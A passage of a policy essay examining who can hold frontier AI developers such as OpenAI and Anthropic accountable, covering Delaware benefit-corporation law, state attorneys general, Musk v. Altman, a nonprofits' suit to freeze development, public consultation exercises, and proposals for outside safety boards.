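| Courts | Nobody; they apply the law | Evidence that the parties produce | Violations that someone with the right to sue can prove |
| Legislatures | Voters of a state or country | Testimony and documents | Almost any future conduct, by passing a law |

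Employees are among the best-informed groups, but not the most representative. They can recognize a dangerous model long before the public hears of it, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used a letter to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive within days. But many of them own stock, and they never had to justify their decision to back him to anyone outside the company.

Partners may notice that a developer is drifting from its mission and invest anyway. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a 2018 message from Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, written after Altman described plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit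 thing on its back." Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Its managers worked for Microsoft's stockholders, so OpenAI's donors could hardly rely on them to protect a charity's purpose.

Customers can leave, and many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that users have "no exit and no voice", partly because they cannot take months of conversations to a competitor, but I think "no exit" goes too far. Even so, customers can punish a company only for what they have heard about, and people who have never used a chatbot cannot punish it by leaving.

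Customers may also want the opposite of what safety groups want. In a proposed class action, AI users accuse the leading companies of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. The Associated Press reported in September that the users object to company leaders' public support for slowing AI development. In November a federal judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceX's AI division from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That month, nonprofits sued most of the same companies to stop development altogether. Both sets of plaintiffs could say they were defending ordinary people, though no one had elected them to do so.

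### What Delaware law leaves out

The public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Under Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026), the public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to any person because of that person's interest in the benefit. Someone injured by a dangerous model could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, though they might be able to sue the company over the injury.

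Only stockholders can sue to enforce § 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI is not listed, so at its latest valuation plaintiffs would need roughly $25 billion of its stock. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so two thousand people with $1,000 each could meet the threshold, though some kinds of lawsuit also require plaintiffs to have owned their shares when the directors acted.

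Even then, they would probably lose. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that a director meets the balancing duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors who studied the test results and released a risky model anyway would usually meet this standard. A stockholder could also use the same right to sue a board for being too cautious.

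The Delaware Code also limits the consequences of failing the test. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest do not act in bad faith or breach their duty of loyalty just by getting the balance wrong. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years, but the statute does not require it to report to the people it affects.

Delaware's courts have had few chances to interpret these rules. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes *Drakes Landing* as the first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe stockholders when selling control of the company. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The court held that the directors did not have the usual duty to seek the highest price.

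Law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. They are allowed to protect the public at stockholders' expense, but the public has no right to make them do so.

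OpenAI's charitable parent partly makes up for the lack of voters, because attorneys general can enforce a charity's mission. Anthropic has no charity above it, so an attorney general would probably have to use laws that apply to any business, such as those on consumer protection.

### Officials who answer to voters

California, Delaware and Florida all elect their attorneys general, so voters there have a more direct connection to them than to any safety board. The connection is still weak. Delaware has only about a million residents, while people all over the world use ChatGPT. Voters also choose an attorney general on many issues besides AI, so even a landslide would be little evidence of how much risk they would accept from a new model.

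The Florida Attorney General's office sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in June 2026, bringing the case "in the public interest." According to the privacy group EPIC, the state wants a judge to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to restrict the collection of children's data.

Florida asked for much more in September, when it requested an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. That request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

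Both cases began with harm the states say ChatGPT has already done to its users, and extended to models that do not exist yet. An attorney general normally needs a violation of law, or at least good evidence that one is coming, before going to court. Suing on that basis suits harms that recur and that a company can repair, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe.

Citizens can ask an attorney general to act but usually cannot force one to. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of civil society groups, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about shares that Altman and other OpenAI leaders held in the chip company Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. ArcaMax reports that the coalition called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing." If Bonta disagreed, the coalition could do little except try to persuade voters to replace him.

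Legislatures have the broadest power, because they can set the safety standard themselves instead of enforcing one that a company wrote. Congress has not yet regulated frontier AI, but Democrats, who won control of it in the November 2026 midterms, stress the need for regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to regulate themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. If he vetoes an AI bill, the United States will have the kind of presidential deadlock that Linz described, and the veto will block a law that might have settled the companies' disputes.

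Elected officials may also learn things that voters do not. Stanger describes an executive order from June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The government chooses the models through a classified process. It sent the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies and does not plan to publish them. If a review is careless, voters may not find out and so could not punish the president for it.

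With Congress inactive, people have turned to judges. At a lawyers' event, the new chief judge of the federal court in Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

### What two lawsuits decided or seek

#### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of those gifts by building a for-profit business. OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to enforce a charity's mission.

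In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument. She explained in her order that until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's supreme court then let others with a "special interest" sue, partly because it was hard for one official to do all the enforcement, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. Donors qualify, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* notes that Musk kept his right to sue even though he gave the money through an intermediary.

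On May 18, after a three-week trial, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims after the legal deadline. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The cutoff dates for the different claims ran from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

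The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. It also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. Musk said he would appeal.

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's restructuring and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. Even if he had won, Judge Gonzalez Rogers might have refused much of this. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as deeply hesitant to undo what public officials had negotiated.

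The case also showed the weakness of relying on people with a special interest to sue. Musk owned a competing AI company by the time he sued, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Gadinis complained in Fortune that the jury had considered whether Musk had been wronged rather than whether everyone else had, but no ordinary member of the public could have brought the second kind of case.

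#### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an immediate order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best current models. As of early December, the court is not known to have ruled on any part of the case.

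If each company's limit were its own best model, the order would also freeze their current ranking, so Meta could not legally catch up with Anthropic. Developers that are not defendants, including those in China, could continue as before.

The nonprofits rely mainly on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and they use the chief executives' own warnings as evidence. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

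Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they themselves have lost money or property. The four nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work because of the threat from AI. That claim is plausible, since California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But the rule requires them to base their case on harm to their own budgets, even though the danger they describe is to everyone.

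The nonprofits suing to stop the development of advanced AI have a larger political aim. In the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund calls for a freeze until the American people "have a say and a stake" in AI's future. A court order could stop development, but it would not give the public a way to have that say.

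Nobody elected the nonprofits either. Grant and Keohane note that few such groups have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and members. The groups can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace ran a costly campaign against Shell over an oil installation called the Brent Spar, then admitted that it had greatly overestimated how much oil was on board. A mistake like this can damage a company's reputation, and if one led to an injunction against five AI developers, it could delay medical research that many people want.

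### Asking the public directly

A company can hold a vote without waiting for a government, as Facebook did from 2009 to 2012. Its users could vote on any proposed change to its rules that drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited much smaller groups to comment on how their models should behave.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they chose | What happened next |
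|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April 2009 | About 665,000 of more than 200 million users | 74% backed new terms | Facebook adopted them |
| Facebook, June 2012 | About 343,000 of roughly 900 million | 87% opposed new terms | Facebook adopted them anyway |
| Facebook, December 2012 | About 670,000 of roughly 1 billion | 88% opposed changes that included ending the votes | Facebook ended the votes |
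| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a research model on them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of possible answers from a model | OpenAI accepted some changes to its rules and not others |

None of Facebook's votes reached 1% turnout, and the threshold was 30%. In June 2012 that meant about 270 million people, more than had voted in any American presidential election. The company's proposal took effect if too few people voted, so everyone who ignored the vote was in effect supporting Facebook. The 30% rule therefore favored management by default, much like a safety veto that lapses unless the board acts in time.

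Lowering the threshold would have made the votes binding but not representative, since people who vote on a website's privacy policy probably care more about privacy than most users do. Anthropic avoided some of this problem by recruiting a sample that roughly matched the American population. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them, using an online platform that Anthropic ran the project on with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The principles that won broad support overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

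The experiment suggests that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But it affected Anthropic's products only slightly. The company later added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of collecting public views. In the 2025 exercise, it compared participants' rankings with its written rules for its models and decided which differences to act on. Because nobody could sanction OpenAI for ignoring the answers, it was consulting the public without becoming accountable to it under Grant and Keohane's definition.

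All these exercises were also limited to what a chatbot should say. Participants did not discuss whether the company should release a dangerous model or how long it should test one first. Those questions divide a safety board and a chief executive, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have let the public decide them.

A small group can influence policy when a government is willing to act on its views. Stanger describes how Taiwan responded to a flood of scams using AI-generated videos in 2024. Its digital ministry recruited a representative group of 447 people by text-message lottery, and they deliberated online. After they weighed the tradeoffs, their support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points, while nearly nine in ten backed requiring labels on AI-generated content. Within months, the government had put some of their concerns into law.

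Far fewer people took part than in any of Facebook's votes, but they were more representative and had time to change their minds. A developer could recruit a similar panel to advise on how much risk is acceptable. It would be harder to share the technical details of an unreleased model with 447 members of the public. The company would also still decide whether to follow the panel's advice, unless a contract or law required it to.

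### Enlightened absolutism and the central bank reply

Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, describing the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) argues that the name is wrong because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He calls this "enlightened absolutism, written down," and compares it to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who supported religious tolerance and abolished torture but left no structure to bind his successors.

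Hall argues that a constitution has to divide power, attach serious consequences to violations and outlast the people who wrote it, though he does not doubt the good intentions of Anthropic's leaders. He also thinks an AI developer differs from a drug company because it might one day have systems that can outmaneuver its regulators and competitors. By then, it would be too late for outsiders to impose limits on it.

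His criticism is strongest where Anthropic can change its promises alone. He published it in January 2026, a month before the company dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. The criticism is weaker when applied to the whole company, because Anthropic's trust can now elect most of the directors, although Boston 25 News reports that one of its four choices needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. OpenAI cannot freely rewrite its agreement with California.

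As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. To answer the objection that rivals would race ahead, he suggests a company could promise to accept outside review once its main competitors did the same.

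The proposal would divide power without giving the public a vote. Hall's essay leaves open who would appoint the members. He insists that the company must not be able to dismiss whoever enforces the rules, and cites Meta's Oversight Board as a body given its power by contract. Stanger sees the same board as a warning, because Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote Meta's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. An outside board can do little if the company decides which questions it reviews.

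Defenders of safety boards can reply that democracies often leave difficult decisions to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates, and judges sometimes have a duty to resist the officials who appointed them. Voters might choose lower interest rates before every election and regret the inflation later, and they might likewise want a useful model released at once.

This is a good argument against putting every release to a vote. But central banks did not choose their own task. Congress has directed the Federal Reserve since 1977 to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and could change those goals by passing a law. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. Citizens in both countries can therefore replace the people who set the central bank's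 goals, even though they don't vote on interest rates.

The European Central Bank is a harder case, because its goal comes from a treaty that member states can change only unanimously. Even so, elected governments wrote that treaty and could amend it.

No elected body gave OpenAI or Anthropic the job of deciding how much risk the public should bear from AI. Changing OpenAI's mission requires the Foundation's consent, and a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust. Congress could override all of this with a statute, so the companies are still subject to democratic control. But unless Congress acts, an AI developer will continue with goals it wrote for itself, unlike the Federal Reserve, whose goals Congress wrote.

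A legislature could treat developers more like central banks by setting the goal and leaving decisions about individual models to experts. In the earlier ten-day test example, a law might require more testing whenever the expected harm from an accident, including harm to the public, exceeded the cost of delay. The chief executive would then have to count all of the harm instead of only a quarter of it. The board and chief executive could still disagree about whether the risk was 1% or 5%, but the public's representatives would have decided how much weight to give public safety.
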